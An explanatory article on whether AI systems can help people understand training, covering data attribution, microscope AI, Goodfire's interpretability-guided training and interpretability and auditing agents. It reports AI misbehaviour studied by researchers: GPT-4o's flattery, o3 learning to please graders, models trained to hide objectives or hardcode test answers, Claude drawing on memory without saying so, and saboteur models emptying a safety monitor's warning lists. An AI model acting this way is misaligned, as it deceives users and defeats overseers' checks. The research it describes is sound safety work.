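# Whether AI systems can help humans understand how AI training works in order to build safer successors

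## What developers know about training, and what an AI explanation would have to add

A large language model is a computer program that writes text, and often code, by applying patterns learned from training data rather than rules written by a programmer. Developers choose the data, the design of the model and the procedure that adjusts it during training, but they may still be unable to explain why the finished model behaves as it does.

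Some researchers hope that an AI system could study a trained model, or the records of its training, and explain to people what had happened. People would then use the explanation to train a safer successor, meaning a later and usually more capable model. In *Scalably Understanding AI with AI*, Steinhardt described an AI system as a pipeline from training data through learned internal representations to observed behaviour, and asked whether AI could help people understand each part. His own tools started with the internal representations. They generated descriptions of what makes a single unit inside a network active, and he judged these descriptions at least as good as human ones. Explaining why training produced that unit is a much larger task.

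### How a language model is made

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple units that pass numbers to one another through connections of varying strength. These strengths, called weights, hold what the model has learned. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model's output comes closer to some target.

In pre-training, a network learns to predict the next piece of text. Developers feed it billions or trillions of examples, many from the internet, and the training procedure adjusts the network's weights whenever it predicts badly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any passage but has no consistent way of answering a question.

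Everything after that is post-training. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, does it. Its developers first fine-tune the base model, training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data, in this case ideal responses written by people or existing models. Then they apply reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and the procedure changes the weights to make higher-rated responses more likely. The rating combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer without a human judge. Developers usually save copies of the model along the way, called checkpoints.

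According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from using more computing power when models run, and less from making models bigger.

### Why the procedure does not settle the behaviour

Developers don't specify what the model will compute in any of these steps. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings, observes that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei quotes his Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah, who says that AI systems are "grown more than they are built". Like gardeners, developers set the conditions for growth but don't determine every detail of the result.

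One difficulty is that a program can earn the same reward by learning different things. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a well-known experiment in which a game-playing program was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right end of the level, and the program learned to run right. While the coin stayed there, developers could not have told from the program's score whether it had learned to seek the coin or to run right.

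Changes to training also interact. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. The developers knew exactly what they had changed. They had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. The standard pre-release tests and a small trial with users had looked good, although some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it.

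### Four kinds of explanation

"Explaining training" can mean at least four things, and an AI system might provide one without the others. To see the differences, suppose a company trains a bookkeeping assistant, and the finished model tells some users their accounts balance when they do not.

The company may want to know which data or which reward caused the false assurances. In the invented case, a helper traces them to 400 fine-tuning conversations in which a bookkeeper soothed an anxious client before checking the figures. The company retrains without those conversations, and false assurances fall from 12% of answers to 2%. OpenAI carried out a real investigation of this kind when it searched for the reason its models kept mentioning goblins (discussed below). *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) similarly traced a harmful behaviour in OLMo 2, an openly documented language model, to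 contaminated preference data (pairs of answers with a label on the better one). Removing the suspect examples and retraining reduced the behaviour by 63%. Switching their labels reduced it by 78% but modestly weakened other abilities. People still had to review the groups of behaviours the method found and decide which were worrying.

Retraining once for every suspect example would cost far too much, so researchers estimate the result. The classical estimate is the influence score:

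I = −∇M(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here θ stands for the trained weights, z for one training example, L for the model's error on that example, and M for a measure of the behaviour in question. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training error, which describes how that error curves around the trained weights. If training had given z slightly more weight, by ε, M would have changed by roughly ε times I. The derivation assumes that training ended exactly at a minimum of the error and that H has an inverse. Real training rarely satisfies either condition, and Barez and colleagues report that the original formula performs poorly. Amended versions do better, but their errors still build up over a long training run and their estimates vary with the order of the data.

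The question is also ambiguous. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that some methods estimate what would happen if developers reshuffled the data and trained again, while others estimate how each example affected one finished run. The results differ because data used late in training has more influence. Developers building a successor need to know what would happen if they trained again.

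Knowing which training data caused a behaviour does not explain how the model developed the mechanism, the internal computation that produces the behaviour. In the invented case, suppose the saved checkpoints show that the bookkeeping model adds up columns correctly from early on. Halfway through reinforcement learning, an internal signal that tracks how confident the user sounds begins to override the total. The company then knows when to step in and what to watch in the next run, though it may not yet know which examples strengthened the signal.

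Another question is how a lesson learned in one setting generalises to others. The invented model may have learned to reassure confident people, in which case it will also reassure a confident patient who has the dose wrong. Or it may have learned to skip long sums, which would put an engineer who relies on its calculations at risk, but not the patient. Tests on bookkeeping alone could give the same results in both cases.

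Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and at the safety research group Apollo Research, ran a test of this sort. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on made-up documents. One copy's documents described a grader, the process that hands out reward, as preferring one coding style, and OpenAI's leadership as preferring the opposite style. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The gap between how often the two copies used a given style shows which authority the model follows. Over one reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 model, without safety training, this gap moved towards the grader from the early checkpoints to the late ones, while the gaps between other authorities stayed near zero. The late checkpoint's honesty also depended far more than an early checkpoint's on whether the documents described the grader as rewarding honesty. The model had learned to please graders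 well beyond any one task, but the measurement does not identify which tasks taught it to do so.

The most demanding explanation concerns a training run that has not happened yet. In the invented case, the company asks what would happen if it doubled the weight of the reward for correct totals. The helper predicts that false assurances will fall below 1% and that the model will start refusing to give a total whenever a receipt is missing. The company then runs the training and finds both. Developers can already forecast a model's overall prediction error after pre-training from its size and the computing budget, but they cannot make such forecasts for most behaviour. Biderman and colleagues give the example of an image generator that should show women in a profession as often as official statistics record them. Matching the training data to the statistics does not achieve this, nor does any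 current training method.

### Understanding, prediction and methods that merely work

Developers can forecast the results of training correctly without being able to explain them. They can fit a curve to past training runs and extend it without knowing what drives the curve, or try thousands of training recipes and keep the one with the best score without knowing why it works. Biderman and colleagues treat the ability to predict, intervene in and design training as a sign of progress towards a theory. A theory that provided none of these abilities would hardly count as one, but developers could have all three without having a theory.

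Suppose the bookkeeping company finds by trial and error that adding arithmetic puzzles to the training data removes the false assurances. It still doesn't know whether the same fix will work on next year's model. A researcher who knows that the model had learned to give way to confident users can predict that the puzzles will help when there is a sum to check, but not on a question of tax law, where there is none. The best practical test of whether anyone understands a method is whether they can predict where it will fail.

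As many engineers would point out, AI has advanced very far without such understanding. The Wright brothers flew using wind tunnel measurements, well before aerodynamics could explain them. Biderman and colleagues acknowledge this success but object that methods found this way give limited guidance when the scale changes. The objection is especially relevant to successors, because nobody has yet tried the methods on them. They also warn about automated research, where AI systems generate the hypotheses and run the experiments. If people cannot follow that process, systems will improve faster, but people will understand their failures no better than before. An AI helper could therefore produce safer models for a while without explaining anything to people.

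### What research on checkpoints can and cannot do

People already study how models change over training, and an AI helper would have to improve on their results. The clearest success concerns induction heads, small components that let a model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the same text. For example, after A B C A B, they help it predict C. Barez and colleagues recount that these components appeared abruptly in the models studied, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens (word-sized pieces of text), just as the models became much better at using earlier context. The timing alone was weak evidence that the components caused the improvement, so the researchers changed the network's design to let the component form within a single layer. One-layer models then showed the improvement, which they otherwise never do, and deeper models showed it sooner.

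Forecasts have had narrower successes. One group fine-tuned small models on a task and could then predict whether a capability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computing. Another group built a predictor of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers meant the score to measure. The predictor reached 0.82 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Developers can also change the training data before a run begins. In the largest such experiment the survey describes, researchers filtered material related to biological hazards out of the pre-training data for models with 6.9 billion weights, and the models did not acquire the targeted knowledge. It is not yet known whether such filtering stays effective and affordable at the size of the leading models.

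Research on training is weakest at early warning. Nearly all the evidence that a change inside a model precedes a change in its behaviour is retrospective. Researchers analyse the finished mechanism, derive a measurement from it, and apply that measurement to saved checkpoints. Someone watching a live run has no finished mechanism to analyse. Barez and colleagues outline a full cycle in which developers monitor a quantity during training, set limits for it in advance, intervene when the model crosses them, and test again afterwards. No published system carries out the whole cycle at scale. Explanations can also go out of date within a single run, because the components that carry out a computation may change while the ability persists. An AI system that correctly identified a warning sign before the behaviour appeared would add something this research mostly lacks.

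### Four questions for every case

A claim that an AI system helped people to build a safer successor has to survive four questions.

An AI explanation of training would have to include something people did not already know. An AI that only restated OpenAI's own account of the flattery episode, however clearly, would have discovered nothing.

People need to be able to understand and check an AI's finding about training. Accepting it because it sounds right is not enough, since plausible explanations are easy to produce. Biderman and colleagues cite experiments in which standard interpretability methods, the tools for working out what a model's internal numbers represent, gave convincing readings of untrained networks with random weights.

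One test of a discovery is whether it changed how anyone trained a later model. Many useful responses, such as filtering the finished model's output, leave training alone. The OLMo 2 researchers did repeat part of the training with altered data, but they produced a corrected version of the same model, not a more capable one.

There is some reason to expect a method's benefit to shrink when it is applied to a more capable model and measured on a held-out test, meaning one that played no part in finding the method. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) scored harmful training examples by how much each one contributed to wider misbehaviour, then retrained models on data filtered by those scores. The scores worked best on the model used to compute them, and still worked on other model families, but less well. A successor may differ from its predecessor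 in capability as well as in family.

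## Reading a model's knowledge without letting it act: the "microscope AI" proposal

Researchers can study a trained network's weights without ever using it to answer questions, and the microscope AI proposal builds on this. Developers would train a model to predict some body of data, but would not deploy it as an agent (a system that takes actions in the world). They would use interpretability tools to work out what it had learned, and leave people to act on that knowledge.

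The best-known account of microscope AI is *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019), in which the researcher Evan Hubinger, posting as evhub, describes Olah's opinions. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.) Olah, the Anthropic co-founder quoted earlier, led an interpretability team at OpenAI at the time. He replied that the description was pretty accurate, but added that Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen had deeply influenced the idea and that Nick Cammarata had coined the term.

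evhub explains the difference with Google Translate. In ordinary use it turns one sentence into another, whereas a microscope would open up all the linguistic knowledge that the program relies on to do so. Olah thought that nobody could understand a model without also coming to understand the data it works on.

He nevertheless ranked microscopes last of four uses for interpretability, behind checking models before release, designing them deliberately and giving them feedback on how they reach their answers. He expected agents to be more useful and therefore to outcompete microscopes commercially. He thought microscopes might last for a while if the leading group of developers were far ahead of the next group.

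Developers who want to build a safer successor need more specific knowledge from a model than facts about the world. The sceptical post *Take 1* (Steiner, 2022) describes the hope that people would learn how a first AI manages to be so clever, then build a second that is just as clever and does nothing it shouldn't.

### Building a new model from a corrected account

A later version of the proposal describes a four-step procedure intended to achieve this. Suppose a county wants to know which of its bridges need repair.

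1. **Train an untrusted network.** The county trains one on photographs of bridges, and it gives the right verdict on 94% of test photographs.
2. **Extract a human-readable account.** Interpretability tools suggest that one part of the network measures the widest crack and another measures how much of the steel has rusted. Another part responds to a contractor's logo in the corner of the photograph. A final part calls for repair if the crack is wider than 5 mm, if rust covers more than 30% of the steel, or if the logo is present.
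3. **Correct the account.** The engineers know that the county sends this contractor only to bridges already in trouble. They cross out the logo and shorten the final rule.
4. **Train a new model to follow the corrected account.** Engineers measure cracks in a few thousand photographs, and a small network learns to imitate them. Another small network learns to judge rust in the same way, and one more learns to apply the rule to the two measurements. The county can then train a single network to copy the whole assembly, which makes it cheaper to run.

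This approach is attractive because a mistake in reading the old network should make the new one less accurate rather than less safe. If the tools mislabelled the rust detector, ordinary tests will show that the new model judges bridges badly. If an auditor instead misreads a network and approves it, the misread computation keeps running. The rebuilt model doesn't contain that computation, because the engineers taught it only what the account describes. This assumes that a network trained on human judgements will keep imitating people on similar photographs, and that the copying step introduces nothing new.

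The procedure needs tools that can explain nearly everything that makes the original network useful, whereas an audit can concentrate on a few worrying behaviours. It is also hard to choose the right level of detail for the explanation. An instruction to multiply two numbers can easily be copied exactly but explains nothing about bridges, while "judge the state of the structure" is easy to understand but too vague to reproduce what the network did. Developers could preserve accuracy by leaving difficult parts of the old network in place, but they would then be trusting computation that nobody had understood. The proposal suggested experiments on image classifiers but reported no results.

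### Whether the contents could mislead the reader

Training shapes a chatbot's answers partly according to how people react to them. In a comment on evhub's post, Steven Byrnes saw avoiding this as the main safety advantage of microscope AI. The model would not work out the effects of its outputs, so it could not choose them to manipulate or deceive anyone. Developers would build the tools for reading the model separately, after training.

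Byrnes did not think this solved the problem, because training might still produce a network with its own aims. He half-jokingly imagined training one in an underground bunker, on encrypted data, then cutting the power and digging it up for inspection. Even then, he wrote, an ambitious misaligned system could have left manipulative traps for whoever examined it. In the bridge example, a component might behave like a crack detector on every photograph the engineers try but do something else on photographs they haven't tried.

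One proposed safeguard is to check the network during training and stop if it starts searching for ways to achieve a goal. It is hard to decide which kinds of search should count, because a network that predicts a chess champion's moves well probably has to search for good moves. Forbidding all such search would remove much of the knowledge people wanted to read.

The safety advantage is real but limited. Olah thought that reinforcement learning makes a much wider range of accidents possible than training a model to predict. Leading language models now go through extensive reinforcement learning, so the argument fits them less well than the pure predictors it was made for. The argument also weakens if an AI agent reads the model and reports back (the subject of the next section), because people would again be relying on sentences that an AI had chosen.

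### How much of a network people can read

Steiner doubts that people will ever reverse-engineer a powerful model in fine detail. He grants that researchers can explain how InceptionV1, an image classifier, detects curves. They might work outwards from there to fur textures and nose shapes, and eventually to how it tells dogs from cats. But he says neural networks "leak", meaning that many parts have weak connections to many others, and these connections affect how well the network performs. If researchers tested their account by swapping the network's internal signals for dog and cat, he expects the swap would be brittle and information would get through by routes they had missed.

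Neel Nanda, a prominent interpretability researcher, commented on the post but did not dispute this. He praised Steiner's advice that developers should have good arguments for a model's safety before training starts, so that interpretability only has to check the details those arguments depend on. Another commenter, beren, agreed that nobody will understand every circuit in time, but suggested that perhaps a fifth of the circuits account for four-fifths of what the network does. Beren also argued that deception would need large-scale coordination across the network, which would make it easier to catch. Automated tools could then narrow down what people have to inspect.

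Steiner answered that a lot of important thinking in a language model may go into the last 0.01 bits of prediction error per token. Over a text of 1,000 tokens, that adds up to 10 bits, which changes the probability the model gives the whole text by a factor of about 1,000. A circuit that reduces prediction error only slightly can still matter a great deal to what the model can do.

Any test of whether an account is complete has the same difficulty. Olah's colleague Gabriel Goh, answering a question under evhub's post, proposed that a faithful account should be able to replace the original network with no effect on final accuracy. He ruled out mere approximations. This standard is demanding, but an accuracy test of ordinary size would hardly detect the omission of rare behaviour. If a model behaves dangerously in one answer out of 10,000, an account that leaves out that behaviour still matches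 the model 99.99% of the time.

The county faces a milder form of this problem. Its rebuilt model is right on 88% of photographs, compared with 94% for the original. When the engineers cover the logos, the original falls to 91%, so half of the six-point gap came from a shortcut that nobody wants back. The other three points came from something the account missed. It could be a sag in the road deck, which an engineer would want to know about, or another shortcut, and the scores don't show which.

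Olah had a reason to expect reading to become easier. He had found that better image classifiers had clearer concepts than weaker ones, and he guessed that this would continue until models reached roughly human ability, after which their concepts would become alien. In a later review of the post, Daniel Filan called this evidence weak. Even if a network uses simple concepts, people may not be able to recover them from its weights, just as neuroscientists struggle to recover a person's concepts from the wiring of a brain. Filan pointed to Go as a natural test. Players had learned a good deal by watching superhuman programs play, but he knew of no new Go knowledge that anyone had got from looking inside one. He could not tell whether this was for lack of trying. (A chess experiment discussed below did better.)

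Later developments have mostly favoured Steiner. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that its interpretability team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda described the team's new aim as tackling safety problems on today's models, using tasks that show whether a method works. The podcast host Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, reported that the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead". AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* goes further and questions the goal itself, arguing that meteorologists forecast the weather without following every molecule and that people may have to study AI systems at a similarly high level.

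Dangerous behaviour may still be detectable. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* accepts that a network could in principle hide deception undetectably in its weights. But ordinary training finds only algorithms that can be learned step by step, and these may be much easier to recognise than ones built to hide. Barez and colleagues think it is unclear whether current methods are good enough to catch failures that behavioural tests miss. A partial understanding of a network may still be enough for an audit that looks for something specific. The replacement procedure needs a far more complete understanding, which nobody is close to having for a leading model.

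### Knowledge that also makes models more capable

Anyone who learns how a model works can use the knowledge to build a stronger one. *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability* lists this among the ways the research could do harm. Byrnes tried to limit the worry by arguing that knowing what a particular trained model computes is very good for safety, while knowing why a design or learning procedure works well mostly helps capabilities.

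Olah replied that many people expect one to lead to the other. Most experiments give a researcher only one or two bits of information, whether the error went up or down. Seeing what the new model had learned could give far more. In InceptionV1, for instance, the neurons that detect three-dimensional curvature form in one place, so a designer who wanted a model that was better at recognizing shape might add neurons there. While Olah's team was considering this, someone else added layers at random, tried a dozen other changes, and got much better results.

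Olah bases his defence on that story. Understanding does little to speed up AI unless it can compete with trial and error. If it can, developers also start to build systems they understand, and Olah expected that benefit to outweigh the harm of faster progress. Another commenter, Raemon, raised an intermediate case, in which people understand enough to build something very powerful but too little to make it safe. Rohin Shah thought this less likely than the simpler outcome, in which people who understand their systems are better at getting those systems to do what they want.

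Olah himself reported evidence that weakens his argument. When he asked leading researchers what would make them care about interpretability, nearly all said they wanted it to show them how to improve their models. He concluded that the field would grow much faster once it could do that, and that it would also begin to help capabilities at that point. Byrnes's distinction does little to reduce this risk either, because people who want to train safer successors need to know how training works as well as what one finished model computes.

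### Goodfire's plan to steer training as it happens

Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, wants to use them during training, whereas microscope AI would have people study a finished model. Goodfire wants to see what a model is about to learn from each training example and then choose which of those things it learns. *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, a 2026 essay by Goodfire researcher Thomas McGrath, calls this "intentional design". The essay sets out the company's own direction, and Goodfire published it at about the time it announced a round of investment.

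McGrath's illustration is a text that does simple arithmetic in pirate slang. A model trained on many such texts gets better at arithmetic and also starts talking like a pirate. To separate the two lessons, Goodfire uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that splits a model's internal activity into features, many of which people or AI systems can label. It then gives each feature i a score:

sᵢ = (1/T) Σₜ aᵢ(t) (dᵢ · g(t))

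T is the number of tokens in the text, aᵢ(t) is how active the feature is at token t, and dᵢ is the direction in the model's internal activity that represents the feature. The gradient g(t) describes how the training error would change if the model's internal activity at token t changed. A large positive or negative score means the example pushes strongly on the feature.

Deleting the pirate features from the update does not work, because the model finds another way to learn the slang. McGrath says other algorithms succeed but does not describe one. His main practical example is a method for reducing hallucinations, or invented facts. A probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, checks answers for hallucinations, and reinforcement learning rewards the answers that pass. The probe reads a frozen copy of the model, so training cannot alter the internals the probe relies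 on. Goodfire reports that the method kept working over billions of tokens of training and that the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model.

Critics fear that such training will make the tools less reliable. Olah and his co-authors had already warned, in a passage evhub quotes, that a model optimised to look right through an interface may learn to fool the people using the interface. In the online discussion *Goodfire and training on interpretability*, one commenter suggested that choosing among parts of an update differs from just punishing bad thoughts. Another replied that it would help only if people could interpret every part correctly, since otherwise the training pressure shifts to the parts they do not understand. McGrath suggests training with one set of tools and testing with another. He admits that this is still hypothetical and that the tools may share blind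 spots, because the most successful ones make the same assumption about how models represent things.

The commenters offered arguments but no experiments, and no outside group appears to have published a test of the method. The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, a podcast interview with McGrath and a colleague, calls the hallucination method a proof of concept. Goodfire says its current techniques shape only relatively simple behaviours. In a convincing test, another laboratory would apply the method to a larger model and check the result with tools not used in training.

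Even a successful test would not show how much people had learned. McGrath imagines a language model that uses written principles to decide what a model in training should learn from each example. People would write the principles, but they would not need to read the individual decisions or understand what the finished model had learned.

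## AI agents that investigate another model's internals

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (OpenAI, 2023) used GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, to describe individual neurons in GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019. First, GPT-4 read short texts in which a number beside each token showed how active the neuron had been, and wrote a short description, such as "words to do with weddings". GPT-4 then received only the description and some text, and predicted how active the neuron would be at each token. Finally, a program scored the description by comparing the predictions with the real activity. The score was close to 1 if the two rose and fell together, and close to 0 if they were unrelated.

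The loop needed no human judge, so OpenAI could run it on a whole network. But it had no step for finding counterexamples to its descriptions. Suppose a neuron responds to any list of names, and the texts that activate it most are wedding guest lists. The description "weddings" would predict its activity well on similar texts but fail on a football team sheet, which the loop would not search for. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) calls such one-shot descriptions brittle and better suited to exploration than to explanation.

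Researchers have since replaced most of the loop. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so they usually describe the features of a sparse autoencoder instead. They often ask a model only whether a text would activate the feature, which is easier than predicting its activation on every token. The biggest change is that the model writing the descriptions can now choose its own experiments. This makes it an interpretability agent, an AI system that forms hypotheses about another model's internals and tests them.

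### An agent that revises its own descriptions

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando built a system with one part that finds features and another that explains them. If a user asks for features related to Spanish, the finder runs Spanish and other texts through the target model and picks out features that are much more active on the Spanish ones. A language model then rejects at least 96% of these candidates.

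The explainer agent starts with one or more hypotheses about a feature. For each hypothesis, it writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 closely matched texts that should not, then runs them all through the model. Each hypothesis is scored on seven measures. Some use the feature's actual activity, such as the difference between its average activity on the two sets of texts, divided by the usual spread. For others, a language model rates how well the description fits the texts or uses the description to predict which texts activated the feature. The agent then revises the hypothesis based on its weakest scores. For example, if the description fits many texts that leave the feature inactive, it is probably too broad. The agent stops after a fixed number of rounds or when the best hypothesis stops changing. If two quite different hypotheses do about equally well, it reports both.

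A one-shot description linked one feature in Gemma 2, an openly available Google model, to knowledge of technology and troubleshooting. After two rounds, the agent found that the feature responded to informal French in that context, which the first description did not include.

It is less clear how often revision helps. With Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude 4 Sonnet as the agent, a revised description ranked first for about 80% of features. But the original was ranked against up to four revisions, and if all five differed only by luck, a revision would rank first 80% of the time. The chance figure would be lower if the revisions closely resembled one another, as they did for the French feature, so the result may still be evidence that revision helps. A direct comparison between the original and the last revision would have been easier to interpret.

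A description of when a feature is active also does not establish what the feature does. In one demonstration, the researchers strongly suppressed a feature that the agent had found using prompts about explosives. The model became less likely to refuse a dangerous request, but it still refused an unrelated illegal one and answered harmless questions normally. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) compared ten agent set-ups on 20 tasks. The agents came close to an expert baseline at telling concepts apart inside a model, but fell well short at this kind of control, where they had to use what they found to steer the model's output.

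### Six published analyses, and why matching them proves little

A circuit is a group of components that together carry out one task. Many of these components are attention heads, which move information from one place in a text to another. Human researchers have worked out what each component does in a handful of circuits. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent could reproduce six of these analyses.

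| What the model has to do | Model | Components | Groups the experts found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work out which of two people received something | GPT-2 Small | 18 heads | 6 |
| The same | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
| Complete a span of years with a later year | GPT-2 Small | 8 heads, 4 other layers | 2 |
| Predict an acronym | GPT-2 Small | 8 heads | 3 |
| Name the colour of an object in a list | GPT-2 Medium | 27 heads | 3 |
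| Recall which object is in which box | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 |

The agent used Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model. It received 20 prompts and the list of components, and studied one component at a time. In each round it read the latest results, wrote three to five hypotheses and chose the next experiments. It could check which words an attention head attended to, or translate the model's intermediate signals into the words they favoured. It could also test how the answer changed when a component's output was replaced with its output on a different prompt.

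The agent also wrote new prompts. In the first task, the model reads that Mary and John went to a store and John gave someone a drink, and it has to work out that he gave the drink to Mary. The agent tried the same sentence with talking instead of giving, then with a company and a client instead of two people. It made about 14 tool calls per component. Claude then grouped the components that seemed to do the same job, and GPT-5 judged the explanations by matching each one to one of the experts' explanations.

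The agent's explanations often matched the experts', though seldom perfectly. The same was true of a much simpler system, in which Claude received a fixed set of results and explained them in a single attempt. Letting the agent design its own experiments did not consistently improve its explanations.

Haklay and colleagues then found several reasons to distrust the agreement. One was that some of the experts' answers were doubtful. According to a published analysis, one head in Pythia-160M attended to the previous token, but the agent's experiments did not consistently support this. When the researchers checked 150 ordinary texts, the previous token got the most attention in only 42% of cases, so an agent that reported this accurately would have lost marks.

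Comparing final answers also ignores how an agent reached them, so a lucky guess scores as well as a careful investigation. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) proposes judging interpretability research by rerunning its code as well as reading its report. The evaluator is an AI agent, and its developers restricted its access to files because they saw a risk that it would alter the research it was checking.

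The models' memory of published results is a more serious problem. When the researchers asked Claude what it knew about the circuit for the Mary and John task, it listed individual heads and their jobs without running any experiment. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of remembering the published answer. Claude's recall was not apparent from its work, because it had not mentioned recognising the task, mostly avoided the published terms, and still got some heads wrong. On the box task, Claude did not report knowing the published findings but still guessed a similar algorithm. Because so few circuits have been studied, a well-informed guess can come close to the published answer.

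To see whether Claude was using its experiments at all, the researchers mixed the results with a shuffled copy of themselves:

noisy result = (1 − α) × original + α × shuffled

Accuracy hardly fell until α passed 0.7, then dropped sharply for both systems. Claude must have relied partly on the results, since shuffling them would not have affected answers recalled purely from memory. But at moderate noise, it may have either detected the pattern despite the noise or recalled the answer from memory, and the test cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

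The alternative that Haklay and colleagues propose needs no expert answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change what the model does. Each head has one set of weights that determines where it looks (KQ) and another that determines what it copies (OV). The researchers swap each set separately and define the distance between two heads as:

dist(h₁, h₂) = ½ (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV)

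The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how much a swap changes the model's next-token probabilities, and is zero if they don't change. Groupings are scored from −1 to 1, and a grouping scores well if heads are close to others in their own group and far from heads in other groups.

The researchers scored five of the six analyses this way. Random groupings scored between −0.28 and −0.18, and the experts' groupings between 0.02 and 0.21. The agent's average score was between the random and expert scores on every task. Its runs varied a good deal, and its best run scored higher than the experts on three tasks, so a user could run it several times and keep the most coherent grouping. On four of the five tasks, higher-scoring groupings also tended to agree more with the experts' groupings.

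An agent could score well on this check by remembering the published groups, or by grouping the heads correctly even if it described every group wrongly. Haklay and colleagues call the method a proof of concept.

Agents can rely much less on memory when nobody has published the circuit they are studying. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 84 small networks that carry out known programs, such as counting or sorting, so that they could work out each component's role from the program. Claude Sonnet 4.6 assigned 79% of the components to the correct category out of five, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common category. Gemini 3.1 Pro worked out what the whole network did in 83% of cases. The models did worse at describing single components in writing, with the best averaging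 0.59 out of 1.

The stronger models usually formed sensible hypotheses but failed to test them properly. They left steps out of their plans and wrote code that crashed or never resolved the question. GPT-5.4 planned the soundest tests, yet only 52% of its attempts to run code worked. The circuits were also tiny, averaging about two components each. In a naturally trained model, Llama-3-8B, the agent using Claude correctly explained 8 of 10 components of a circuit for adding three numbers. But that circuit came from a published study, so the agent could again have drawn on memory.

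### Finding a behaviour that somebody planted

Researchers can also create a known answer in a full-sized language model by training a behaviour into it. In an auditing game, one team does this and investigators who do not know the behaviour try to find it. Anthropic ran such a game with human teams in 2025. It had trained its model to exploit known biases in a reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning, and then trained it not to reveal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden objective. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and that the team without them failed.

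In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, an AI investigator played the same game. It could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It won 13% of the time, partly because it tended to stick with an early idea. When many copies worked in parallel and another agent pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Anthropic had used this game to develop the agent, so these figures may overstate its ability.

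A second Anthropic agent wrote tests for a behaviour that a researcher named, and in 88% of runs its test distinguished a model with the behaviour from one without it. A third agent held hundreds of probing conversations and uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to read the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

*AuditBench* extends the game to 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model from Meta. Each version has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or cheating on coding problems by writing in the expected test answers. Sheshadri and colleagues taught each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess, using a milder method and a tougher one that also penalised past confessions. The investigator, a small model called Claude Haiku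 4.5, made 16 attempts at each target with each set of tools. An attempt succeeded if any of up to ten final guesses was right.

The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat alone. The most useful tool raised this to 58.0% by having another model write many opening passages, which the target then continued as plain text, outside any conversation. Tools that read the target's internals helped less. They raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for models taught from documents with the milder training against confession, but lowered it by almost 4 points for models with the tougher training. The hardest targets had learned from example conversations and had the tougher training. Success on these averaged 22.2%, and no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points.

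The investigator often had the evidence it needed but didn't recognize what it meant. On the model that cheated at coding problems, a sparse autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming questions, but the investigator kept asking general questions about code. Another model became steadily more peppy as a conversation went on, and the investigator mistook this for flattery even though summaries described it directly. The investigator also neglected good tools. One tool let it have the target continue plain text, but it had to write the openings itself, and in two-thirds of runs it never used the tool.

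A stronger investigator might make fewer of these mistakes. But planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find, because narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model. A flaw that emerged gradually over ordinary training could be spread more widely through the model.

People can make up for some of what an agent misses. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a blind test of five variants of Claude Sonnet 4.5, three of which had been trained to sabotage Anthropic's work, though not to hide it. When one saboteur had to fix a crashing safety monitor, it made the monitor's lists of warning signs come back empty. An auditing agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts, and a human researcher with two hours to review the results correctly classified all five models.

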